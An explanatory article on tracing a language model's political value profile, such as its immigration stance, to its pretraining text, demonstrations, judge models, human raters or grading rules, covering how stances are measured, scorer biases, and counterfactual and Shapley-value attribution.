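# Attributing a trained model's value profile to its judge, pretraining data or human raters

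## How a language model is trained and where its opinions could enter

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. A chat model is a language model that its developers have trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. People ask chat models about topics such as immigration, abortion and welfare, and the answers often lean in recognisable directions. Those leanings across many topics make up the model's value profile. Attributing a value profile means finding out whether it came from the text the model first learned from, the example answers it copied, or the people and programs that graded its attempts.

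*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) studies how a model's values change in training. Its introductory example is the question "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", which the model answers neutrally before its training as an assistant and in favour of immigration afterwards. Quite possibly nobody set out to teach it that. Following the question through the training stages in order helps show where the change could have come from.

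### Pretraining

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text. The result is called a base model. Most developers say little about the text they use, so the most useful example is Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). The institute released all its training data, along with the code and intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Its pretraining used between 5.5 and 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs and other documents. Two shorter stages followed, one weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering, the other towards long documents.

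A base model does not reliably answer questions. Given the immigration question, it may continue with an opinion column, a forum argument or a list of further questions, because all of those follow such questions on the web. Bhatia and colleagues had to add the word "Response:" after each question to get their base models to reply. If a base model has an opinion, it is something like a tendency to continue the text in favor of one position more often than another. The most obvious possible source of that tendency is the mix of positions in the training text. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled several training corpora and used a language model to classify the position each document took. In their sample of the Pile, a public pretraining corpus, 459 documents supported restrictive migration policy and 533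 opposed it.

Base models can also be trained on assistant-style text. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instruction data and worked-out reasoning into the second stage, to prepare the model for the assistant training that followed.

### Supervised fine-tuning

All training after pretraining is called post-training, and it usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts, pair each with a good example answer, called a demonstration, and train the model to reproduce these answers. The model is still trained to predict the next token, but it now learns to answer questions at about the length and in about the tone of the demonstrations. It can also learn when to take a side and when to decline.

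Language models now write many of the demonstrations that people used to write. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired 40 contractors to write demonstrations for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, and ended up with about 13,000 training prompts. Ettinger and colleagues trained the chat version of Olmo 3 on more than two million prompts, and other language models wrote many of the answers. They replaced answers from older OpenAI models with answers from the newer GPT-4.1. For the version that reasons at length before replying, two Chinese models, DeepSeek R1 and QwQ-32B, wrote most of the demonstrations. A new model's answers about immigration may therefore reflect the habits of an older chatbot.

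Demonstrations can affect a model's political opinions even when their makers had no political aim. Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned the same base models on two popular datasets, both made to teach general instruction-following. Models trained on WildChat, which consists of real conversations with GPT-3.5, became largely neutral on immigration. Models trained on Alpaca, which consists of synthetic tasks with answers from another OpenAI model, leaned towards supporting it.

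### Raters, reward models and judges

After SFT the model can answer, and developers then train it to answer better. To do this, they need a signal of which answers are good. That signal can come from a person, a model trained to predict people's choices, or a general-purpose language model acting as a grader.

A human rater looks at two or more answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, or ranks them. This is easier than writing a good answer, but it's slow, and training may require scores for far more answers than anyone could read. A reward model is therefore trained on the raters' comparisons to score any answer, with higher scores for answers the raters would probably have preferred. Ouyang and colleagues collected rankings on about 33,000 prompts, trained a reward model on them, and used it to score answers to about 31,000 prompts without human labels. A rater who never saw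 a question about immigration could still have affected the answer to one, through whatever the reward model generalised from that rater's other choices.

A judge, here, is a language model whose comparisons or scores are used to train another model. It doesn't need to be trained on raters' choices. Developers give it a prompt, one or two answers, and written grading instructions, and it returns a preference or a score. It can therefore replace the rater or the reward model. Training on these signals is called AI feedback.

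### What the training does with the signal

The model being trained is called the policy, to distinguish it from whatever is scoring it. Three methods of using the scores are common.

Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a second network, called the critic, estimates the expected score. Training makes answers that beat the estimate more likely and answers that fall short of it less likely. A penalty also discourages the policy from drifting far from where supervised fine-tuning left it. A strong penalty therefore keeps the model's opinions, such as its stance on immigration, close to what the demonstrations taught.

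*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, a method that uses neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers and learns from their scores. The training data are pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against the model's starting point. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, points out that the model writes no new answers during training. Because the pairs are fixed in advance, DPO can teach a stance directly only if the preferred and rejected answers differ in stance, or in something that tends to go with it.

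Ettinger and colleagues built much of Olmo 3's preference data without having a rater or judge compare the two answers in each pair. They took the preferred answer from a large model, Qwen3 32B, and the rejected answer from a much smaller model in the same family, Qwen3 0.6B, because they expected the large model's answer to be better nearly always. If the large model handles immigration differently from the small one, that difference enters training as a preference, although no rater or judge expressed it. For the chat version, they also added pairs that GPT-4.1 had judged.

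Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) returns to scoring answers that the policy writes. The policy answers the same prompt several times (eight for Olmo 3), and training uses each answer's score only relative to the group's average. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect training data, lists SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning as the three usual parts of current post-training and notes that GRPO is more efficient than PPO because it drops the critic.

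Suppose the policy answers the immigration question eight times. Five answers lay out both sides, and the judge gives each of them 8 out of 10. The other three take a side and get 6 each. The two-sided answers score above the average of 7.25, so training pushes the policy towards laying out both sides. If all eight had received the same score, the policy would have learned nothing from them, and Ettinger and colleagues discard such groups. The judge needn't have any view about immigration, or even about balance, to prefer the two-sided answers. Ettinger and colleagues remark that language-model judges tend to prefer longer responses, and an answer that covers both sides will often be longer.

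Much of the reinforcement learning in current models leaves little room for opinion. For Olmo 3, a program checks mathematical answers against a reference and runs code against tests. The judge (again Qwen3 32B) scores general chat, which supplies just under 50,000 of the roughly 172,000 prompts for the chat version. Some of these prompts come from a collection of real conversations that includes political debates, so questions like the one about immigration could plausibly come up. Ettinger and colleagues also removed the penalty for drifting from the starting model, so the judge's scores can change the model more than they could under standard PPO.

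### The candidate sources

A stance on immigration could therefore have entered at five places. The fifth, the written rules, is easy to overlook because the rules affect the model only through the people or models that apply them.

| Source | Who chooses it | What outsiders can usually see | Remedy if the stance comes from here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | The developer, by picking collections and filters | All of it for a few fully open models, little or none for the rest | Filter or reweight the corpus, then pretrain again |
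| Demonstrations | The developer, by picking prompts and the people or models that answer them | The dataset for fully open models; for others, perhaps a description | Rewrite or replace the answers |
| Judge | The developer picks it, but another company may have trained it | Its name, if the developer reports it | Use a different judge |
| Raters | The developer or a contractor, through hiring and screening | Often a headcount and a general description | Recruit other raters |
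| Written rules | The developer's own staff | Sometimes the full text | Rewrite the rules |

Ettinger and colleagues publish the rules they gave the judge for chat. They told it to be "impartial" and as objective as possible, and to finish with a score from 1 to 10. It had to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, creativity, level of detail and whether the answer follows the user's instructions. The rules include no guidance on political questions, so the judge has to decide whether a helpful answer about immigration takes a position. A different judge with the same rules might well score the same answers differently, and so might different human raters. Ouyang and colleagues say that their procedure fits the model to the preferences of "mostly our labelers and researchers", and they don't claim that it captures human values more broadly.

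How much of this an outsider can inspect depends mainly on how the developer released the model. With a closed model, outsiders see only its answers and what the company chooses to describe. An open-weight model can be downloaded and run, but its training data usually stay private, and sometimes the version from an earlier training stage does too. Ettinger and colleagues note that Qwen3 32B has no released base model, so nobody outside the company can test how it answered the immigration question before post-training. Fully open models such as Olmo 3, Marin and Apertus come with their data. Even with Olmo 3, outsiders can read the demonstrations that GPT-4.1 wrote and the rules that Qwen3 32B applied, but they can't trace why those two models write and score as they do, because the models' makers have not published the training data.

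### Why the diagnosis matters

The remedies in the table take very different amounts of time. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model, the pretraining stages took about 47 days on a cluster of up to 1,024 GPUs, and all of post-training took about nine days. A developer has to repeat nearly all of this training after changing the corpus, but only the last step after rewriting the judge's rules, which takes an afternoon.

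Developers already act on guesses about where a model's values come from. Ettinger and colleagues removed demonstrations whose reasoning reflected "Chinese political values", a precaution that makes sense mainly if models learn values from demonstrations. Bhatia and colleagues think demonstrations matter most and recommend curating them carefully. Ceron and colleagues found that models' stances track the stances in their training text. They want developers to document the composition of a corpus so that people can trace a model's behaviour to its source. They doubt that developers can balance a corpus between left and right, and don't ask them to try.

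A company that misidentifies the source of its model's opinions can waste all the work it puts into changing them. If it decides that its raters are too much alike, for example, it might recruit a far more varied group to relabel its existing preference pairs. But Bhatia and colleagues found that in most pairs in two widely used preference datasets, the preferred and rejected answers took nearly the same stance and differed instead in length, tone or style. Raters with opposite views on immigration would have almost nothing to disagree about on pairs like that, and the retrained model would probably answer the immigration question much as it did before.

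## What a value profile is and how it is measured

To say that a retrained model answers the immigration question much as it did before, somebody has to turn its answers into numbers. Bhatia and colleagues do this by classifying the stance of each answer, meaning the position it takes on a topic: support, neutral or oppose. They define the model's value on a topic T as an average of these classifications:

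v(T) = E[ p(s | x, y, T) ], for s = support, neutral, oppose

Here x is a question about the topic, y is an answer the model generates, and p(s | x, y, T) is the probability that the answer takes stance s. E is the average over all the questions and answers. The result is three numbers that add up to 1. The value profile is the set of these triples, one per topic.

The probabilities come from a scorer, in this case OpenAI's GPT-4o, which reads the question, the answer and the name of the topic and picks one of the three stances. Bhatia and colleagues record how much probability it gives to each stance, so an answer that only hints at support can count as 0.6 support and 0.4 neutral. Suppose a model answers two questions about immigration, twice each (the numbers are invented):

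| Question | Answer | Support | Neutral | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should we stop immigration? | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Should we stop immigration? | 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Should firms hire more workers from abroad? | 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Should firms hire more workers from abroad? | 2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| **Average** | | **0.4** | **0.5** | **0.1** |

The model's value on immigration is (0.4, 0.5, 0.1). The scorer judges the stance towards immigration itself, so a "no" to the question about stopping immigration counts as support. Bhatia and colleagues use 50 questions on each of 11 topics and sample five answers to each question.

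The shares of answers that support, stay neutral on, or oppose a position give more information than a single left-right score. A model that supports immigration in half its answers and opposes it in the other half gets (0.5, 0, 0.5), while a model that never takes a side gets (0, 1, 0). A left-right score would place both models in the middle.

### Facts, refusals and personas

A value profile covers only questions that call for a judgement. "What is the current immigration rate?" has an answer that can be looked up, so a model that gets it wrong has made a factual error. In practice, factual questions and questions of judgement can be hard to tell apart. Chalkidis (2026), in *Templated or fully synthetic?*, had people sort prompts on contested issues into requests for information and requests for an opinion. They often classed questions that need a value judgement, such as whether mass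 immigration benefits the host country, as requests for information.

Refusals are harder to exclude, because Bhatia and colleagues' neutral category includes answers that avoid taking a stance. A model that sets out both sides of the abortion debate can therefore get the same score as one that declines to discuss it. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, gave ten chat models a political questionnaire without insisting that they pick an option, then read 100 of the answers that didn't pick one. In 95% of these answers, the model stressed that it could not express an opinion, but only 6% were refusals, while 63% argued for both sides and 22% argued for one. Chalkidis counts refusals separately and leaves them out of the average, which seems better when training may also have changed how often the model refuses.

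The profile also describes the model's default behaviour, without an assigned persona. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemma 3 27B with and without a persona. By default, 71% of its answers to economic statements were left-leaning. When the prompt asked it to answer as a right-wing libertarian, 85% were right-leaning, but this second figure mostly measures how well the model follows instructions.

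### The instruments

Most studies of political lean have relied on questionnaires written for people. The best known is the Political Compass Test, a website with 62 statements such as "all authority should be questioned". Respondents rate each statement from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The site converts their answers into two scores between −10 and 10, one economic (left to right) and one social (libertarian to authoritarian). In *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) gave 24 chat models this test and ten others. On the Compass, the models averaged −3.69 on the economic axis (left) and −4.19 on the social axis (libertarian). Most of the other tests gave similar results, but the Nolan Test classified most of the same models as centrist.

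Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, object that the Compass's makers have documented little about how they developed and tested it, and that some of its statements, such as one about astrology, are irrelevant. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends it as a consistent basis for large comparisons, partly because Rozado's results mostly point the same way across tests. That defence is fair for comparing chat models with one another, but the test's format is also a problem. Röttger and colleagues found that several chat models never chose an option until the prompt told them to, and that even the most compliant ones failed to choose about a quarter of the time. If a model chooses only when the prompt forces it to, its score partly reflects how it responds to being forced.

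Another approach compares a model with groups of people. Researchers pose a multiple-choice survey question, read off the probability the model gives to "A", "B" and so on as the next token, and check which demographic group's answers are closest. A model that matches one group might have learned from that group's writing or ratings. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) tested this method on 43 models with 25 questions from a US census survey. The models strongly tended to pick answers by their label, especially "A". Once the researchers averaged over answer orders, the base models spread their probability almost evenly over the options, whatever the question. Such a model will look most similar to whichever group is most evenly split, so the match is not evidence about its training data.

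Voting-advice websites put the same policy questions to voters and candidates. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025) used 192 elected members of parliament's answers to the questionnaire from Smartvote, a Swiss site. They showed a model one member's answers to 60 questions and had it predict that member's answer to another question. They repeated this across members and subtracted the members' actual share of "yes" answers from the model's average prediction. This method has the advantage of comparing the model with a known population, but predicting Swiss politicians' answers isn't quite the same as taking a stance when a user asks.

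Free-text answers are closest to what users see, and Bhatia and colleagues' definition is based on them. Faulborn and colleagues collected 88,110 answers, nearly all free text, to 89 statements from the Compass and the World Values Survey, a long-running academic survey. They subtract the share of answers that disagree from the share that agree, separately for left-wing and right-wing statements. The overall score is the right-wing figure minus the left-wing figure, divided by two, so it runs from −1 (left) to 1 (right). If a model agrees with 60% of left-wing statements and disagrees with 20%, its left-wing figure is 0.4. If it agrees with 30% of right-wing statements and disagrees with 50%, its right-wing figure is −0.2, and its overall score is −0.3. A model that agrees with everything gets 1 on both sides and 0 overall. The researchers also wrote a politically reversed version of every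 statement to make this check for indiscriminate agreement work.

### How easily the scores move

Small changes in wording can change a score substantially. Röttger and colleagues varied only the opening question of the prompt, for example by asking for the model's "view" instead of its "opinion". One version of GPT-3.5 moved from (−1.5, −1.9) to (−3.2, −4.4) on the Compass, which is more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test. It gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 statements, but it stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant throughout, so the direction of its lean was more stable than the size. Debevc and colleagues sampled 300 combinations of language, instructions, answer format and other features for each model, and found that changing the language alone often moved a coordinate by 0.5 to 0.8 points.

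Scores based on free text also depend on how the prompts are worded. Chalkidis compared prompts made by inserting a topic into a fixed template with prompts that a language model wrote in the style of real users. Both sets were meant to be neutral. On a scale from −2 to 2, where negative scores lean towards urgent climate action, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 mini scored −1.63 on the templated requests for information about climate change and −0.39 on the model-written ones. The template used the phrase "the climate change and the appropriate policy response", which apparently implies that the problem is serious. A researcher who used only the templated prompts would have reported a strong lean that was largely due to the wording of the prompts.

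Fine-tuning also changes the scores, sometimes for reasons that have little to do with politics. In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four open models on political and non-political datasets and ran the test 2,693 times. Sampling settings such as temperature hardly mattered, but fine-tuning shifted the scores significantly, and non-political text did so about as often as political text. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), two versions of a model were fine-tuned on different sports preferences. Their answers to political questions had similar distributions, and both were more scattered than the original model's. Some of their explanations were gibberish. This shift looks more like damage than a new set of values. Anyone who wants to show that political training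 data changed a model's stance should therefore compare that model with one fine-tuned on neutral data, as well as with the original.

### Why base models are hard to score

Attribution often depends on measuring a base model, and the instruments work worst on base models. Rozado also gave his 11 tests to five base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families, and on average they scored near the political centre. His own summary of *The Political Preferences of LLMs* compares them with a simulated respondent that picks every answer at random. Debevc and colleagues worked out that random answers on the Compass average to exactly (0, 0). A base model near that point may be moderate, or it may not be responding to the statements at all, so its score alone doesn't show that pretraining leaves a model neutral and later training adds the lean.

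Rozado's other figures suggest that the base-model results could well be noise. On average, 42% of the base models' responses were unusable, compared with 11% of the chat models'. When he checked samples of his automatic scorer's decisions himself, he agreed with it on 93% of chat-model answers but only 56% of base-model answers. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.91 for the chat models and 0.41 for the base models. Rozado calls the base-model results inconclusive and adds that a lean from pretraining could stay hidden until fine-tuning brings it out.

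Debevc and colleagues distinguished models that answer at random from models with moderate views by measuring the share of a model's individual answers that pointed in the same political direction, which would be 0.50 by chance. The small Gemma 3 1B scored 0.50 on both axes, whatever persona the prompt asked for. It chose one of the two "strongly" options for almost 80% of the statements, but strong answers in opposite directions cancelled out. This was a chat model, but the same check would work on a base model.

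A base model that ignores the question can still score away from the centre. If it always picks the first option on the Compass, "strongly disagree", it scores 4.36 on the authoritarian side. Haller and colleagues hoped that their method would suit base models, because continuing a half-finished questionnaire is close to what pretraining teaches. But the base version of OLMo, a predecessor of Olmo 3, answered "no" in all 1,222 trials. The base versions of Llama 3.1 gave more varied answers but, on average, predicted the politicians' answers less accurately than always guessing the majority answer would.

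### The scorer as a confound

The scorer that reads free-text answers is usually a language model too, and it may have leanings of its own. For this reason, *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) used three judges from across the political range seen in its early results. Grok-4.1 was furthest right, GPT-4.1-mini furthest left, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in between. The study put eight models through 20 role-play scenarios, and the judges rated the political values in each response, with overall scores from −100 (right) to 100 (left). The judges agreed closely, with kappa between 0.84 and 0.91.

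Close agreement among the three judges doesn't rule out a shared lean, so Khetan and Khetan gave them three control answers. The judges clearly distinguished the left-leaning answer, which averaged 50.1, from the right-leaning one, which averaged −62.3. But the balanced answer averaged 15.5, on the left side of zero. Seven of the eight models under test averaged between 25 and 39. If 15.5 is the true neutral point, the lowest of those seven is about nine points left of neutral rather than 25. One control answer is too little to recalibrate a scale, and that answer may not have been perfectly balanced, but zero on a scale like this is still an unreliable marker of neutrality.

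A constant error does little harm in a before-and-after comparison. If the scorer adds 15 points to every answer, the difference between the two checkpoints stays the same. Errors that depend on how an answer is written do more harm, because training also changes the writing. Rozado's scorer, for example, was much less reliable on base models than on chat models. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (Ryu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) added typos, slang and broken punctuation to chatbot answers about social stereotypes. The judges switched from "neutral" to seeing a leaning far more often than the reverse, up to 120 times as often. Nobody has shown that this also happens with political answers, but base models often write messy text, and a scorer might well find stances in it that aren't there.

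Researchers have several ways to limit the problem:

- **Unrelated scorers.** Chalkidis used three judges, none from a developer whose models were under test, and took the majority verdict. *Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of international conflicts, used a judge from outside the model families it tested, then rescored everything with a second judge.
- **A purpose-built classifier.** Faulborn and colleagues trained one on 1,320 answers that one of them had labelled by hand. They kept only its confident decisions, which cost them about a third of the data.
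- **Rescoring.** Bhatia and colleagues rescored 25,000 answers with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose the same stance as GPT-4o 93% of the time. This matters because OpenAI models had also written the answers in both of their fine-tuning datasets.

### What a fair comparison needs

Both checkpoints should answer the same questions, because the choice of questions can change a score more than training does. Each question also needs several wordings. Kamal and colleagues found that the effect of fine-tuning depended on the prompt for two of their four models, so one wording could show a large shift and another almost none.

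Each wording needs repeated samples. With 50 questions and five answers to each, an estimated stance probability near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.03 if all 250 answers are independent, and about 0.07 if the five answers to each question always agree. Using the same questions for both checkpoints removes some of this noise, but a change of 0.05 on one topic would still be weak evidence.

The scorer must also be unrelated to the judge that supplied the training signal. Suppose a judge wrongly scores mildly pro-immigration answers as neutral and rewards them for balance. Training will make such answers more common. If the same judge then measures the result, the model will appear more neutral when it has actually moved towards supporting immigration.

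## What it means to attribute a value to one source

Attributing a value to one source means making a claim about why a model's stance changed. Even a fair comparison between two checkpoints shows only that it changed. Attributing a model's support for immigration to the judge, for example, means claiming that the stance would have been different if the developer had changed only the judge and kept the same pretraining text, demonstrations, prompts, written rules and amount of training. The size of the judge's effect is the difference between the two resulting models' value profiles. Usually only one of these models exists, so researchers have to train the other or estimate how it would have answered.

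The counterfactual idea of causation comes from philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) credits its best-known form to David Lewis, who held that a cause makes the outcome differ from what would have happened without it. *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to training stages, defining a stage's effect as the finished model's performance minus the performance of a model whose training skipped that stage. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) covers the same comparison for a single training example, which is how a prediction would change if somebody altered or removed that example.

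Leaving out a source to measure its effect makes sense for one training example or a late stage of training, but not for pretraining. A model without pretraining can't write a sentence, so it has no stance on immigration. Attributing a value to pretraining text therefore means replacing the text with other text, and the answer depends on the replacement. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Suzy steals a coconut cake, eats it and falls ill because she is allergic to coconut. Stealing the cake made her ill compared with leaving without it, but not compared with buying it, because she would have eaten it either way. Similarly, a judge might change a model a great deal compared with no reward training, but hardly at all compared with another judge that has the same tendencies. A developer choosing between judges needs the second comparison.

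To find the judge's effect with "everything else the same", researchers change the judge and leave the demonstrations as they were, even if one model supplied both. GPT-4.1, for example, wrote demonstrations for Olmo 3 and judged some of its preference pairs. Lewis excludes reasoning backward from different judgments to a different model, and from there to different demonstrations.

### Claims that fall short of attribution

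A model can resemble a source without having learned anything from it. If a model and its judge both support immigration in 70% of their answers, the model may have learned this from the judge, or both may have learned it from similar web pages. A judge can also change a model's stance without sharing the new one, for example by simply preferring longer answers.

Timing is better evidence. If support rises from 40% to 70% during supervised fine-tuning, that stage made a difference compared with stopping before it. But the rise doesn't show that the opinions in the demonstrations caused it. Kamal and colleagues found that non-political text can also shift political scores, so a different set of demonstrations might have had a similar effect.

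Showing that a source contains the value is weaker still. Ceron and colleagues' sample of the Pile had hundreds of documents on each side of migration policy, so one could cite it to explain a lean in either direction. Preference data can be even more misleading. If both answers in every pair support immigration, the dataset is full of support for it, but DPO training on those pairs doesn't directly push the model towards that stance.

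### The ideal case

For one kind of training, it is possible to work out exactly how the judge and the starting model combine. This is reward training with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Write π(y) for the probability that the policy gives answer y, and π_base(y) for the probability that the starting model gives it. Training looks for the policy that maximises

E[ r(y) ] − (1/β) KL(π, π_base)

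Here r(y) is the judge's score and E is the average over the policy's own answers. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y)/π_base(y)) over the same answers. It is zero if the two models are identical and positive otherwise. A larger β makes the penalty weaker relative to the scores.

Multiplying everything by β doesn't change which policy is best, and it allows both terms to go into one average:

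−E[ log( π(y) / (π_base(y) exp(β r(y))) ) ]

Now define a new distribution, with Z as the constant that makes its probabilities add up to 1:

π\*(y) = π_base(y) exp(β r(y)) / Z

The average above then equals log Z − KL(π, π\*). Z doesn't depend on the policy, and the KL term reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π\*. So the best policy is π\*, which makes the tuned probability of an answer proportional to its base probability times exp(β × reward).

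*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) derives this result and points out that it has the form of Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. That paper uses β for the weight of the penalty, so it divides the reward by β. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the reward by β, as this section does.

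Suppose that every answer either supports or opposes immigration, and that the score depends only on which it does. Dividing the tuned probability of support by the tuned probability of opposition cancels Z. Taking logarithms then gives

tuned log-odds = base log-odds + β × (reward for support − reward for opposition)

The log-odds of a probability p are log(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 at 50%, positive above it and negative below. If β times the reward difference is 1, the log-odds rise by 1. A base model that supports immigration 60% of the time goes from log-odds of 0.405 to 1.405, or about 80%. A base model at 40% goes from −0.405 to 0.595, or about 64%.

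| | Before reward training | After reward training | Judge's effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model A | 60% | 80% | 20 points |
| Base model B | 40% | 64% | 24 points |
| Difference between A and B | 20 points | 16 points | |

The same judge, with the same scores and penalty, raises one model's support for immigration by 20 percentage points and the other's by 24. It would add less than one point to a model that already supported immigration 99% of the time. So no single percentage is "due to the judge" on the probability scale. The judge's effect is always 1 on the log-odds scale, but users notice how often the model takes a side, which is a probability.

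### Turning effects into shares

It is still possible to put a number on how much of a stance came from the judge. Model B before reward training (40%) and model A after it (80%) differ by 40 points. Changing the base model first adds 20 points, and adding the judge then adds another 20. Adding the judge first adds 24 points, and changing the base model then adds 16. These orders apply only to the calculation and are unrelated to the order of training.

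The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players, averages the two orders. The judge gets about 22 points and the base model about 18, which add up to the whole gap. As shares, that is 56% and 44%. For n sources, Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2025), in *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, give the general formula for the value of source i:

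φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other sources, and |S| is the number of sources in S. In the immigration example, v(S) would be the model's support for immigration when the sources in S are the actual ones and the rest are the comparison ones. The fraction in front is the proportion of orders in which exactly the sources in S come before i. The calculation needs a model for every combination of actual and comparison sources, so five sources need 32 models.

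The shares depend on what the finished model is compared with. Comparing it with a base model at 50% instead of 40% raises the judge's share from 56% to 72%, even though the judge and the finished model are the same. The choice of scale can also change the shares, but here using log-odds only lowers the judge's share from the original 56% to 55%. Shares can be negative too. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026), which uses Shapley values to trace numerical errors in reinforcement learning, reports negative shares for changes that on average made the errors larger. A judge that pushed a model away from its final stance would also have a negative share, and the other shares would then add up to more than 100%.

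Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, argue that small, reasonable changes to the quantity being divided can substantially shift such values. Tamine and colleagues, however, got broadly consistent results when they valued nine sources of preference data using three different reward models to measure quality. Still, a statement such as "56% of this stance comes from the judge" means very little unless it also specifies the comparison model and the scale.

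### What the ideal case assumes

The formula describes the best possible policy, which real training may never reach. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that PPO and GRPO only approximate the objective in practice. GRPO would differ from the formula even if training ran to convergence. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, worked out where it converges when there are two possible answers. With groups of two, and a penalty weight equal to the margin by which the judge prefers one answer, the tuned probability of that answer is the square root of its base probability. The base model at 60% would go to 77% and the one at 40% to 63%. These are shifts of 0.83 and 0.95 in log-odds, so the judge's effect isn't constant there either.

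With very large groups, only the ranking of the two answers matters, because GRPO divides the scores by their spread. Vojnovic and Yun's formula implies that, at a common default penalty weight of 0.04, the better-scoring answer ends up with at least a 99.8% probability, provided the base model ever gives it. A judge with a slight preference for one stance could in theory produce a model that almost always takes that stance.

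*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that without a penalty, the objective no longer includes the starting model. Korbak and colleagues show that the best policy then gives only the highest-scoring answer or answers. Ettinger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 without the penalty, but its answers surely didn't narrow to that extent. How far the judge moved the model must therefore depend on things the formula leaves out, such as the number of training steps.

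The two-stance version also assumes that all answers with the same stance get the same score. If a judge scores answers only by length, with longer ones scoring higher, it will push a base model towards supporting immigration when that model writes long answers in favour and short ones against. The same judge won't change the stance of a base model that writes long answers on both sides. The scoring rule has different effects on the two models, even on the log-odds scale, because they express their stances differently.

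Another assumption is that the reward doesn't depend on the base model, but it may well. Christian and colleagues found that reward models built from different base models score value-laden words differently. If a developer builds the policy and the reward model from the same base, changing that base changes both.

Finally, the stages must not interact. Tamine and colleagues prove that, for DPO and similar methods, each dataset shifts the log-odds between two answers by a fixed amount, regardless of the starting model or the order of the datasets. The proof assumes that every stage reaches its optimum and takes the previous stage's model as its starting point. In their tests on four small model families with up to nine datasets, changing the order made at most twice as much difference as changing the random seed. That is encouraging, but they measured the gap between preferred and rejected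 answers, and the result may not hold for political stances. Order does seem to matter in some controlled runs on values.

Pretraining is the hardest stage to attribute without retraining. Zhang and colleagues estimate a stage's effect from records of the training run, and their worst-case bound on the error grows exponentially with the number of steps between the start of the stage and the end of training. On chest X-rays, however, their estimates correlated more strongly with the results of retraining for the first of three stages (0.93) than for the last (0.74). These experiments were small, and whether the method works on large models is still an open question.

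### When either source would have been enough

The counterfactual definition is misleading when either of two sources could have produced the value alone. Suppose a base model supports immigration 40% of the time, and the demonstrations and the judge each add 3 to its log-odds. Either one alone would raise support to 93%, and together they raise it to 99.6%. A developer who replaces the judge with a neutral one sees support fall by less than seven points, and might conclude that the judge hardly matters. Replacing only the demonstrations gives the same result, but replacing both lowers support by almost 60 points.

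Philosophers call this symmetric overdetermination. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, both rocks hit it, and either would have broken it. Lewis thought such cases made poor tests of a theory because people have no clear judgement about them. The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock later proposed testing each cause with the other absent. If Billy had not thrown, Suzy's throw would have determined whether the bottle broke, so it counts as a cause. In the same test on the model, the judge can add 53 points when the demonstrations are neutral.

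Both figures are correct. The seven points are the effect of replacing the judge and changing nothing else. The 53 points are the lean that the judge alone would bring back after a developer had fixed the demonstrations. The Shapley value averages the two figures and gives each source about 30 points, which is a fair way to divide credit but doesn't predict the result of any change the developer could make.

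### Creating a value and bringing one out

Suppose a base model has a hidden lean, as Rozado thought possible, and the lean appears once fine-tuning on cooking instructions teaches the model to answer questions. Users would never have seen the lean without fine-tuning, so in that sense fine-tuning is a cause. But fine-tuning on gardening instructions would have had the same result, while different pretraining text would not, so the pretraining text created the lean and the tuning revealed it. If the lean instead changes with the content of the tuning data, across different base models, the tuning data created it.

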